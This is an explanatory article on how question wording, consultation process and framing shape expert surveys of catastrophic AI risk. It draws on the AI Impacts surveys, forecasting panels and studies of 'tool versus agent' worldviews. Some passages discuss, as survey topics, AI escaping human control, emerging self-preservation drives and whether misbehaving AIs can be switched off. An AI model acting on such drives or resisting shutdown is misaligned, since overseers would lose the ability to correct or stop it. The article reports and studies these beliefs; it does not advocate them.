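# How framing and process affect expert agreement on AI risk

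## What an expert consultation does and what counts as agreement

An expert consultation is an organised attempt to find out what specialists think about a question that the available data cannot answer. It may be a survey, a series of anonymous rounds, a forecasting tournament, a structured argument between opponents, a joint statement or an official report. A consultation that follows a planned procedure to obtain judgments, often as probabilities, is usually called expert elicitation. Morgan adds in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation* that the judgments should be carefully reasoned and concern the expert's own field. The practice arose in systems theory and decision analysis around the middle of the twentieth century, according to *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* (Knol, Slottje and colleagues, 2010). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change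 and the US Environmental Protection Agency have since used it.

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is a natural subject for expert consultation. Some researchers think that systems more capable than people could escape human control and cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. Others expect capability to grow gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace, or think that designed machines will lack the drives that would make them dangerous. Both sides want to avoid such a catastrophe, but as of late 2026 they still disagree widely.

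### Why ask experts, and how

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can estimate the risk by counting past cases, as an actuary does for house fires. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to New Zealand bays, describes a similar problem with new diseases and nanoparticles, for which data are sparse on both the likelihood and size of the harm.

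Experts may still know a good deal about things related to such a question. Knol and colleagues describe a Dutch study of Campylobacter, a bacterium that can spread while factories process chicken carcasses. The organisers needed numbers for a transmission model, but no experiment had measured them and no expert could reasonably guess them. So the organisers asked twelve experts for probability distributions over other quantities that the experts knew from their work, and calculated backwards from these to the numbers in the model.

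Expert consultation only works if the relevant knowledge exists. Knol and colleagues warn that experts cannot invent it, and that expertise may be lacking on issues that are highly uncertain, controversial or capable of irreversible damage. Catastrophic AI risk fits that description well. Morgan (2014), in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, also rejects elicitation as a cheap replacement for research. He would use it only when the best available research will not provide enough knowledge for a timely decision.

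A consultation runs through six stages, though organisers often loop back to an earlier one. The examples here come from Knol and colleagues.

1. Setting the question. The organisers decide what to ask, over what time span and on what assumptions. In an elicitation on ultrafine particles, a component of air pollution, they told the experts to assume that the particles do cause cardiac events and then to judge how likely each proposed mechanism was. An expert who doubted the assumption could still answer.
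2. Choosing people. For the same study the organisers searched the literature for authors of at least two peer-reviewed papers on the subject, asked those authors for nominations, and invited the scientists with the most.
3. Exchanging reasons. Some organisers skip this. In a study of genetically modified oilseed crops, a doctoral student interviewed the experts one at a time, partly because there was no money for a meeting. Other experts meet face to face or, in the Delphi method, see the group's answers and reasons anonymously and may revise their own.
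4. Combining answers. Aggregation is the arithmetic that turns many judgments into one figure, by a plain average or by giving some experts more weight. It is optional, and it has a catch: the share of experts who hold a view need not match the probability that the view is correct.
5. Reporting. The organisers may publish one figure, the whole spread or an agreed text. The oilseed researchers first published mostly means, minimums and maximums. In later papers they showed the separate answers, because they considered the disagreement one of their most important findings.
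6. Using the result. A regulator writes a rule, a funder pays for research, or nothing happens. Expected use also affects the earlier stages, since some experts will offer a judgment for academic purposes but not as the basis for a regulation or a court decision.

Agreement in the final report may have come from any of these stages. Organisers who invite like-minded people will find agreement before the experts discuss their reasons, and an average does not show how much the experts' views differed.

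### What people can agree on

Experts may agree on a probability, a ranking of risks, an action or a research agenda. Agreement on one does not imply agreement on the others.

Suppose one expert, Vera, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI this century at 20 percent, and another, Tom, puts it at 1 percent. Vera ranks loss of control as the worst danger from AI, while Tom ranks fraud first. Yet both support a law requiring developers to report serious accidents to a regulator, Vera because she wants early warning of systems that evade control and Tom because he wants to catch faulty medical software. Both would also spend public money on better tests of AI systems, each expecting the results to prove the other wrong. If Tom later raised his estimate to 20 percent, they might still disagree about a moratorium on large models, if Tom thinks a halt in one country would let a more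 careless country take the lead.

*Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (Dryzek and Niemeyer, 2006) distinguishes agreement on values, agreement on beliefs about what a policy will do, and agreement on the policy itself. Its example is the Bloomfield Track, a contested road through rainforest in northern Australia. One group put the local community first and wanted to keep the road. Another put the environment first, thought the road harmed it, and wanted the road closed. A third also put the environment first but wanted to keep the road because they believed it would help the environment, for instance because tourists would come to care about the region. The two groups that put the environment first therefore disagreed about the road, and one of them agreed with the group that put the community first. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement, in which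 people settle on what to do but keep their different reasons, an incompletely theorized agreement. Vera and Tom's agreement on the reporting law is another example.

Even a single expert's answers can be inconsistent. In the oilseed study, the interviewer asked each expert to score how strongly each uncertainty affected the conclusion of a risk assessment, and then to distribute poker chips among the uncertainties to show how much they would invest in eliminating each one. The two sets of priorities did not match well, although they should have been roughly the same. Knol and colleagues suggest that the experts may have misunderstood the questions or brought different motives to the two tasks. Either way, the uncertainties that experts rate as most important do not reliably indicate which research they would fund.

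Dryzek and Niemeyer also describe a more modest kind of agreement, which they call meta-consensus. Opponents accept that each other's values are legitimate, or that each other's beliefs are credible, or they agree on which options are in dispute. Vera and Tom would reach it if each granted that a reasonable person could hold the other's figure. Meta-consensus should be possible more often than ordinary agreement, because nobody has to give up their view on the question itself.

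### Why they differ

*Why They Disagree*, a study of podcast arguments about AI, sorts the premises underlying such positions into four kinds: definitional, factual, causal and moral.

A definitional premise fixes what a word covers. If Vera counts a permanent worldwide dictatorship as an existential catastrophe and Tom does not, part of the gap between their figures has nothing to do with AI. They can close that part in a few minutes by agreeing on a definition, but no experiment will close it. Such gaps are easy to miss. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports an elicitation on two industrial chemicals in which the experts had different ideas of what a "policy action" was, which could have influenced their answers.

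Factual premises are about what is or has been true, for example whether an AI system misled its testers in a particular trial. Evidence settles these most directly, as long as both sides see the same evidence.

A causal premise is a claim about what leads to what, for example that training a system to pursue goals also makes it resist being switched off. Researchers can test that claim on existing systems, but they have to extrapolate to systems that nobody has built. Toxicology has long had a similar problem. Knol and colleagues mention an elicitation in which experts judged whether tumour data from high exposures to a carcinogen hold at much lower ones. Nobody could validate the assumption because the lower exposures lay outside the experimental range. Evidence can narrow a causal dispute of this sort without settling it.

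Moral premises concern what matters and how much, such as how much weight to give people not yet born, or who may impose a risk on whom. Evidence cannot settle these, but it can sometimes show that two values conflict less than people feared. Before a citizens' jury discussed the Bloomfield Track, participants widely assumed that any gain for the community would harm the environment. Afterwards, they saw more scope to benefit both.

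A forecast such as Vera's 20 percent combines several of these premises, because it needs a definition of the catastrophe, some facts about present systems and a causal account of how those systems lead to it. A probability stated alone is therefore hard to argue with. Knol and colleagues attribute differences between experts' judgments to unequal background information, different interpretations of the wording, or something more fundamental. They want organisers above all to resolve the differences in interpretation, through group discussion or a trial run, so that any remaining disagreement is about the subject.

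### When agreement is only apparent

An outsider who cannot check a claim directly has to ask why the experts agree on it. Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, argues that the outsider may infer that the claim is true when shared knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He thinks it is when the experts use the same standards of evidence and basic concepts, when varied lines of evidence all seem to support the same conclusion, and when the group is socially diverse. Each condition can hold to a greater or lesser degree. He also adopts the philosopher Margaret Gilbert's point that a group can commit itself to a claim as its official position without each member believing it. A signature is therefore evidence that the signatory accepts the text, but they may not believe it.

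Compromise is the most familiar rival explanation for agreement. Dryzek and Niemeyer give the example of environmentalists who accept "responsible development" in mediation because they expect irresponsible development otherwise. Their first choice has not changed, and they would presumably go back to it if the threat went away.

Conformity is harder to spot because the experts' ratings actually change. When organisers show experts how their answers compare with everyone else's, those with extreme ratings may move toward the middle without hearing a new argument. Knol and colleagues call peer pressure common, difficult to identify and difficult to remove completely.

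Vague wording can make people appear to agree when they don't. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that in March 1951 his American intelligence board judged an attack on Yugoslavia that year to be a "serious possibility". A State Department official later asked him what odds the board had meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest fell somewhere between, although they had all worked on the sentence together and approved it. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and Kent wondered how many of the earlier ones had rested on equally empty agreement.

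Dissenters may also keep quiet. Miller, drawing on work by John Beatty, cites the 1956 US National Academy of Sciences report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed about safe ranges of exposure and hid the disagreement. They feared physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they believed the public could not cope well with scientific uncertainty.

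Experts can also appear to agree more because dissenters leave. If eight of ten experts put a risk at 5 percent and the other two put it at 50 percent, the average is 14 percent. If those two drop out before the final round, the average falls to 5 percent and the spread disappears, though nobody has changed their mind.

In all of these cases, we can ask whether views moved, why they moved, and whether they became more accurate where anyone can check. To answer these questions, organisers need each person's private answer before and after the exchange, including the answers of those who left. Kent's board had no such record, but the Bloomfield jury did. At the outset, none of five options was the first choice of more than four of the twelve jurors, and at the end seven wanted the road closed. Their views had moved to one end of the range rather than to a compromise in the middle. Organisers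 should also record confidence, since the New Zealand researchers found that group elicitation left experts more consistent but also more uncertain.

It is harder to establish why experts changed their ratings than to show that they did. In the ultrafine study, the experts gave a first rating, discussed it as a group, rated again alone and explained any change. The organisers attributed most of the changes to new arguments or to a more uniform reading of the question, but acknowledged that some pull toward the group may have remained. New arguments and a more uniform reading are different explanations, because an expert who revises her rating when she finally understands the question has resolved a difference in definition without learning anything about particles.

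To test accuracy, the Campylobacter organisers included twelve seed questions, whose answers they knew and the experts did not, and used the results to weight the experts. A consultation on AI can do something similar with short-range forecasts whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. It cannot do this with forecasts of extinction, because no one would survive to check them, and experts who do well on short-range questions may not do well on extinction. Knol and colleagues raise a related doubt about general-knowledge questions, because an expert's overconfidence about the weight of the earth may be a poor guide to overconfidence in the expert's own field.

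## How the wording of a question changes the answer

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction, but survey organisers can test whether it changes with the wording of the question. They split a group at random and give each half a different version. If the answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording is responsible. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the longest series of such tests on AI, with four surveys since 2016 of researchers who publish at leading AI venues.

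*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, but the answers date from December 2024. The organisers wrote to 19,874 addresses and about 10 percent replied, according to the Hungarian outlet Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026).

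### A year or a probability

To find out when experts expect machines to outperform people at everything, an organiser can name a probability and ask for the year, or name a year and ask for the probability. Someone with consistent beliefs would give answers that fit the same probability curve either way.

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned each respondent to one of two question forms for the whole survey. Some saw the probabilities 10, 50 and 90 percent and gave a number of years for each. The rest saw fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. In 2023 the average curve reached 50 percent after 17 years for people who gave years and after 34 years for people who gave probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 rounds showed a difference in the same direction. Respondents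 who see a list that runs to 50 years may take 50 years to be a sensible horizon, though that is a guess.

The date that newspapers quoted from this survey, 2047, combines the answers from two halves of the sample. One half's answers gave a date of about 2040, and the other's gave about 2057. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined date since 2022.

The forecast still seems to have shortened between 2022 and 2023. The organisers used both forms of the question in both years, and even the form that gave the longer forecast in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 for the two forms combined in 2022. The effect of wording is therefore a reason to doubt the number of years much more than the direction of the change. Because this comparison depends on asking the same questions each time, organisers who improve a question between rounds can no longer compare its answers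 with earlier ones.

### Every task or every occupation

The gap is larger between two descriptions of what sounds like the same achievement. The survey defines "high-level machine intelligence" as existing when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". "Full automation of labor" exists when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The table shows the year by which the average forecast gave each a 50 percent chance. The first three rounds are from Grace and colleagues, and the last is from Portfolio.

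| Survey round | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

Respondents were randomly assigned to a question, so differences between the two groups of people can't explain a gap of decades between their answers. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what caused the gap, but they point to two differences besides the words "task" and "occupation". Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. And people asked about occupations first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well have led them to give a later date for all occupations.

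Some respondents may also have misread the question as asking about deployment, although both definitions include the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report, makes this mistake when it explains the later date for full automation by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. A researcher who spends 15 minutes on the whole survey could make it too.

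Grace and colleagues derived a third estimate by asking respondents how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it, then extending that rate forward. The median in 2023 was 19 years, compared with 24 for every task and 93 for every occupation. This makes the occupation figure the outlier, although a straight-line projection for one research area is weak evidence about which figure is right. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, a reanalysis by AI Impacts, found that the task figures had received far more coverage, so news readers mostly see the earlier date.

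### Four ways to ask about extinction

In 2023, everyone who completed the survey answered two questions about extinction-level outcomes. In one, they assumed that high-level machine intelligence would exist and divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For the other, each respondent received one of three wordings at random, which AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives in full. All three concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

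| What the 2023 question asked about | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing it, no deadline | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" impact of high-level machine intelligence | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |

Loss of control is one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Yet the median estimate for extinction from loss of control was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general. Naming a specific cause may make the outcome easier to imagine.

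The doubling of the median exaggerates the difference between the two wordings. People answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 percent once more than half of them write 10 or above. Here 51 percent did so for the control wording and 47 percent for the general one, and chance could produce a four-point difference in groups this size. The 2022 round had the same medians, though in much smaller groups, so the wording may still have a modest real effect.

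The same arithmetic applies to the fourth survey. Portfolio reports that the median on the general wording rose from 5 percent to 10 percent. The mean rose only from 16.2 percent in 2023 to 18.3 percent. A headline saying that researchers' fear had doubled would be accurate about the median but would mislead readers about how much researchers' views had changed overall.

People also seem to give the worst outcome a lower probability when they divide 100 percent among five outcomes, because they have to leave room for the other four. The mean for "extremely bad" was 9 percent in 2023, well below the 16.2 percent for the general extinction wording, even though "extremely bad" covers more than extinction and the question was conditional on the powerful machines existing.

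None of the four wordings isolates literal extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the probability is for extinction rather than disempowerment or other very bad outcomes, and some respondents wrote that they had something other than extinction in mind. Two people who both answer 10 percent may therefore be worried about quite different outcomes.

Answers also change when surveys ask about concern instead of probability. In the fourth survey, 46 percent thought that a powerful AI with the wrong goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. In another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern when they answered in their own words. These results are compatible, since a person can take a danger seriously without ranking it first. Concern ratings are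 also ambiguous because, as Grace and colleagues note, a scenario may get a high rating for being likely, disastrous, or both.

### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect on record comes from members of the public. Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates in different ways for the probability of existential risks from AI. One group saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace and colleagues report that answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude between formats, and that people who saw the examples gave the lower ones. Six orders of magnitude is the difference between 5 percent and 1 in 20 million.

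Both formats influence the answer. Asking for a percentage encourages people to answer in whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, or 1 in 100. The lightning example encourages them to think in odds of one in hundreds of thousands. The group that saw the examples also received a new answer form, so it is hard to tell which of the two changed the answers.

Grace and colleagues think AI researchers might react in the same way to some extent, though training in mathematics and knowledge of the subject may protect them. AI Impacts is more sceptical and knew of only one observation of the effect when it replied in 2025. Its best argument is that a researcher who believes the risk is one in a million, but feels obliged to enter a whole-number percentage, will write 0 or 1. It is hard to see why she would write 5. Writing 0 or 1 would also have little effect on the result,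 because the median is the same whether a low answer means 1 percent or one in a million.

AI Impacts also points out that researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities than the rest, although they had presumably seen more examples of rare events. This argument is less persuasive, because people who find a danger plausible are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. Randomly assigning AI researchers to the two formats would provide better evidence than any of these arguments. Even a large effect, though, would not show which format produces more accurate answers.

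### What counts as a catastrophe

Studies of AI risk also use similar names for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey about two sizes of disaster, given to a standing panel of experts and superforecasters (generalists with top records in earlier forecasting tournaments). The MIT AI Risk Initiative set its threshold in deaths or dollars, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. Grace and colleagues describe a 2022 forecasting tournament on extinction and a survey of computational linguists that used nuclear war as its point of comparison.

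| Study | Harm that counts | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth survey of AI researchers | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% (medians) |
| Expert panel, 2026: major harm | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | End of 2050 | Median expert 62% |
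| Expert panel, 2026: global catastrophe | Over 10% of people die within a five-year period | 2050 | Median expert 1% if AI progress is slow, 5% if rapid |
| MIT AI Risk Initiative | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | Five years | 10% without further safeguards |
| Computational linguists, 2022 | At least as bad as all-out nuclear war | This century | 36% agreed that it was plausible |

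The two rows on the 2026 panel report answers from the same experts, whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One newspaper could report that experts think a major AI disaster is more likely than not, and another could report that experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5 percent or less. Readers would think the two stories described opposing camps.

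The figures are consistent because the two events overlap. The major harm event is an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050, and any AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, more than 800 million people, also passes that threshold. For example, an expert might give 62 percent to the major harm event and, to keep things simple, 5 percent to the global catastrophe whatever the pace of progress. Out of 100 possible futures, she would expect 5 to contain the catastrophe, 57 to contain major harm on a smaller scale, such as a failure in a power grid, and 38 to contain neither. She would contradict herself only if she gave the catastrophe a higher probability than the major harm event.

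The 10 percent figures from three studies in the table match only by coincidence, since each study asked about a different outcome. The AI researchers' median is for extinction or disempowerment at any time. The MIT experts' figure is for a loss within five years that could be purely financial. The 2026 panel's median is for a global catastrophe, meaning the death of a tenth of humanity, by 2100 if AI progress is rapid.

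Changing only the deadline in a question can greatly change experts' answers. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find what would change their minds. In one such project on AI risk, sceptics and worried forecasters came much closer to agreement when the question covered a broad set of bad outcomes over a thousand years.

### How to guard against it

Trial runs are the easiest way to guard against unclear wording. AI Impacts asks test respondents to take the survey while explaining aloud what each question means and how they arrive at an answer. This catches ambiguous words before thousands of people take the survey, but it evidently does not catch everything, given the gap between answers about tasks and answers about occupations.

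Randomly splitting respondents between two wordings shows how much the difference matters, and sometimes it matters very little. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave half the respondents an extra example about bias in AI systems. The example made no difference, so they combined the two groups' answers.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general extinction question for an audience at Harvard. The median answer before the event was in the 40 to 60 percent band, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The organisers had added a parenthetical remark to the question and asked people to choose a band instead of giving their own number. The audience had also chosen to attend, came from a different population, and answered more than two years later. The study lists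 all of these as likely reasons for the gap, but it did not split the audience between wordings, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Random splits cannot reveal whether a person would contradict herself, because each person sees only one version of the question. Coherence checks test this by asking one person for several figures that must fit together. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel for the risk of a global catastrophe from AI and from any cause, then computed the ratio for each respondent. With rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the total risk to AI. Anyone whose ratio exceeds 100 percent has made a mistake, and the organisers can ask her to reconsider. Organisers could do the same for automation by showing a researcher her own dates for every task and every occupation, and asking her to explain the gap or revise one of them.

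Readers can misunderstand a result if the report drops the question's wording. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best match for the state of AI. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23 percent, which the institute first reported as an ordinary probability. It corrected the wording after a critic objected, according to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP*. The difference is large, because experts who were all sure that 23 percent of the panel would choose the rapid scenario would also be sure that most of the panel would not.

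### Disagreement that survives a fixed question

People who read the same wording still give very different answers. Portfolio reports that when AI Impacts pooled the three wordings of its extinction question in its fourth survey, 26 percent of respondents put the chance of extinction at 25 percent or more, while about half put it below 10 percent. In 2023, the choice of wording changed the share of respondents answering 10 percent or more by only ten percentage points, far too little to produce that spread.

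Wording also does not explain the differences between groups in the 2022 tournament, where everyone forecast extinction from AI by 2100. The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters'. The estimates are rough, since the tournament had 88 superforecasters and only 59 experts in AI, nuclear and biological risk combined. The 95 percent confidence intervals of the AI experts and the superforecasters overlap slightly, but the interval for the 15 specialists in existential risk, whose median was 4.75 percent, lies entirely above the superforecasters'.

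The written reasons from the 2026 panel suggest what experts still disagree about once the definition is fixed. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk, because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would ever kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to force governments to act first. Better wording would not settle this dispute, because it is about how governments respond to warnings.

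## How the framing of the discussion affects engagement

Many discussions of AI risk never reach a specific dispute, such as how governments would respond to an AI disaster, because the participants don't agree on what to discuss. An organiser may present AI as a tool that people control or as an agent that might escape them. The topic may be present harms or a later catastrophe, engineering or survival. People who dislike the framing can decline the invitation, or attend and argue about the framing. Survey organisers can test the framing of a single question by randomly assigning respondents to different versions, but hardly anyone has done this for a whole discussion. Most of the evidence is therefore much better at showing which views go together than what effect a change of framing would have.

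### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk, often called P(doom). He emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 took part. Two-thirds were academics, 16 percent worked in industry, and 9 percent (about ten people) were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that also funded the survey.

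The respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field took the statements from objections that came up in 42 interviews in which Vael Gates presented AI researchers with the standard arguments for existential risk. The table shows five of the statements, with each group's average rating.

| Statement | Share who agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
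|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

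People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who agreed with one of the last two statements also tended to agree with the other, and he calls that the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent. People with the tool view usually wanted more general AI sooner.

Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, which makes the experts sound more divided than they were. He counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation reached 0.25, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. With links that weak, many people could hold mixed views. For example, 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77 percent agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of the respondents agreed with both.

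The groups also differ less about drives than the two labels suggest. Safety researchers were only slightly more likely than academics to expect self-preservation drives, but they were far more doubtful that people could switch an AI off. Framing the discussion as "tool or agent" would focus it on whether machines will have goals, rather than on the larger disagreement about whether people could still stop a machine that had them.

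The statement about researchers' concern drew the most agreement of the nine. People can agree with it without putting a figure on the risk or even thinking the risk is high. An organiser who wants sceptics to take part might sensibly start with it, although Field did not test whether this improves the discussion.

### What unfamiliarity explains

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which covers methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. For instrumental convergence, 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name, and 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of it,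 which is a slip.)

Respondents who knew AI safety concepts worried more. Among those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15 percent thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If he is right, organisers could narrow the disagreement by explaining a few concepts before the discussion.

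But the correlation has other possible explanations. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their work, and they also worry more than other experts. Only about 25 respondents knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, so the ten or so safety researchers could be a large part of that group. Sceptics who had read the literature and found it weak may also have ignored the email.

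The relation is also weak. The correlation between being familiar with instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for about 5 percent of the variation in answers. Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about standard machine learning than the others did. A sceptic could use the same reasoning to argue that worry comes from not understanding how these systems work, but a survey taken at one time can't establish either conclusion.

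People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Since 51 percent expected self-preservation drives and 63 percent were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", at least 14 percent expected the drives but were unfamiliar with the term.

Field's reading experiment is a better test because Field assigned the texts at random. The first was an excerpt by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, on why machines might pursue the wrong goals. The second was Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and the third was Leopold Aschenbrenner's dramatic account of the near future. The fourth, included for comparison, was a *WIRED* news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose a little overall, but Field found no statistically significant difference between the texts.

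He takes this as a sign that experts' worldviews resist change. He may be right, but only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 per text, and groups that small would reveal only a large effect. Each text also took less than five minutes to read. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a good explanation would change an expert's mind.

### Camps and claims

Field cites name-calling such as "doomer" and "accelerationist" as a sign that the online debate has turned tribal. These labels group people by their conclusions. *Why They Disagree* sorts the premises instead, so readers can check how far the camps really contradict each other.

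Özgecan Koçak, Phanish Puranam and Nghi Truong based their study on the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews whose guests include many AI researchers. Two language models independently broke down each guest's remarks about AI into conclusions and the premises behind them, including unstated premises. A third model combined the two versions, which produced 1,943 conclusions. Two human coders checked the arguments of thirty speakers.

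The researchers then had the models pair every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one by a different speaker. For each pair, the models checked whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions and, if not, identified the premises that clashed. They also separated root disputes from those that would disappear once the speakers settled a root dispute. The results for present facts and forecasts were very different, so it is useful to distinguish the two.

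| | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs compared | 9,182 | 2,358 | 1,030 |
| Pairs that contradict each other | 82% | 37% | 26% |
| Root disputes about what causes what | 40% | 38% | 42% |
| Root disputes about forecasts | 26% | 48% | 11% |
| Root disputes about present facts | 19% | 8% | 7% |

Optimists and pessimists mostly contradict each other on existential risk, but when the topic is relationships, both views could be true in three-quarters of the pairs. Someone who says chatbots comfort lonely people would count as an optimist, and someone who says they displace friendships would count as a pessimist, yet both may be right. Naming the camps at the start of a discussion about relationships would suggest a conflict that often doesn't exist.

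Present facts made up about 39 percent of the premises on existential risk but caused only a fifth of the root disputes. A briefing on current systems, which is a common way to open a meeting, would therefore miss most of what divides these speakers. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a good example. Field reports that Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99 percent and LeCun at effectively zero. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and they agree on the state of the technology. The models found three root disputes between them:

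- whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace
- whether many good AI systems could make a catastrophic failure recoverable
- whether the history of countermeasures to new technology applies when a failure can't be undone.

Four other disputes depended on the first of these. Whether capability will arrive gradually is still a hard question, but two people can start working on it, which they can't do with estimates of "99 percent" and "zero".

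Values played a small part in the disputes about existential risk (11 percent of roots) and jobs (7 percent). They made up about a third of the disputes about relationships, because speakers disagreed about whether an artificial companion can provide real human connection. That figure comes from a small number of conclusions, and the researchers could not rule out that values came up this often only because the speakers talked about them a lot.

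When the researchers grouped the arguments about existential risk by mechanism, the main division was between design and emergence. Optimists saw AI as an artefact whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists saw it as a process that will develop in ways its makers can't foresee. This division resembles Field's tool and agent views, although it comes from a quite different kind of source. The resemblance carries less weight because the researchers matched the two sides' arguments by hand.

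Public speech is limited evidence of what people think. One interviewer chose all the guests, and most of the paired speakers never answered each other. Some of these disputes might disappear in a real exchange, and others might emerge. Speakers also left 43 percent of their value premises unstated, so the models had to infer them and may have missed some conflicts of values. The researchers reply that months of adversarial collaboration on AI risk, in which unstated values had time to surface, also found mainly disputes about causes and forecasts. They designed their method to help bystanders understand a debate and did not test whether it helps the opponents.

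### Present harms and future catastrophe

Some critics object to framing the discussion around extinction. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and discuss the risks AI poses today, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. The UK House of Lords said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. An essay in the magazine *Undark* suggests that the companies that profit from AI lead the calls to focus on extinction partly because warning about a hypothetical threat costs them less than dealing with present harms.

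The charge that extinction risk is a distraction could mean that people who hear about the risk stop caring about bias and misinformation. It could also mean that governments and funders neglect these problems, whatever the public thinks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract people. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Participants read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in subject but not in tone.

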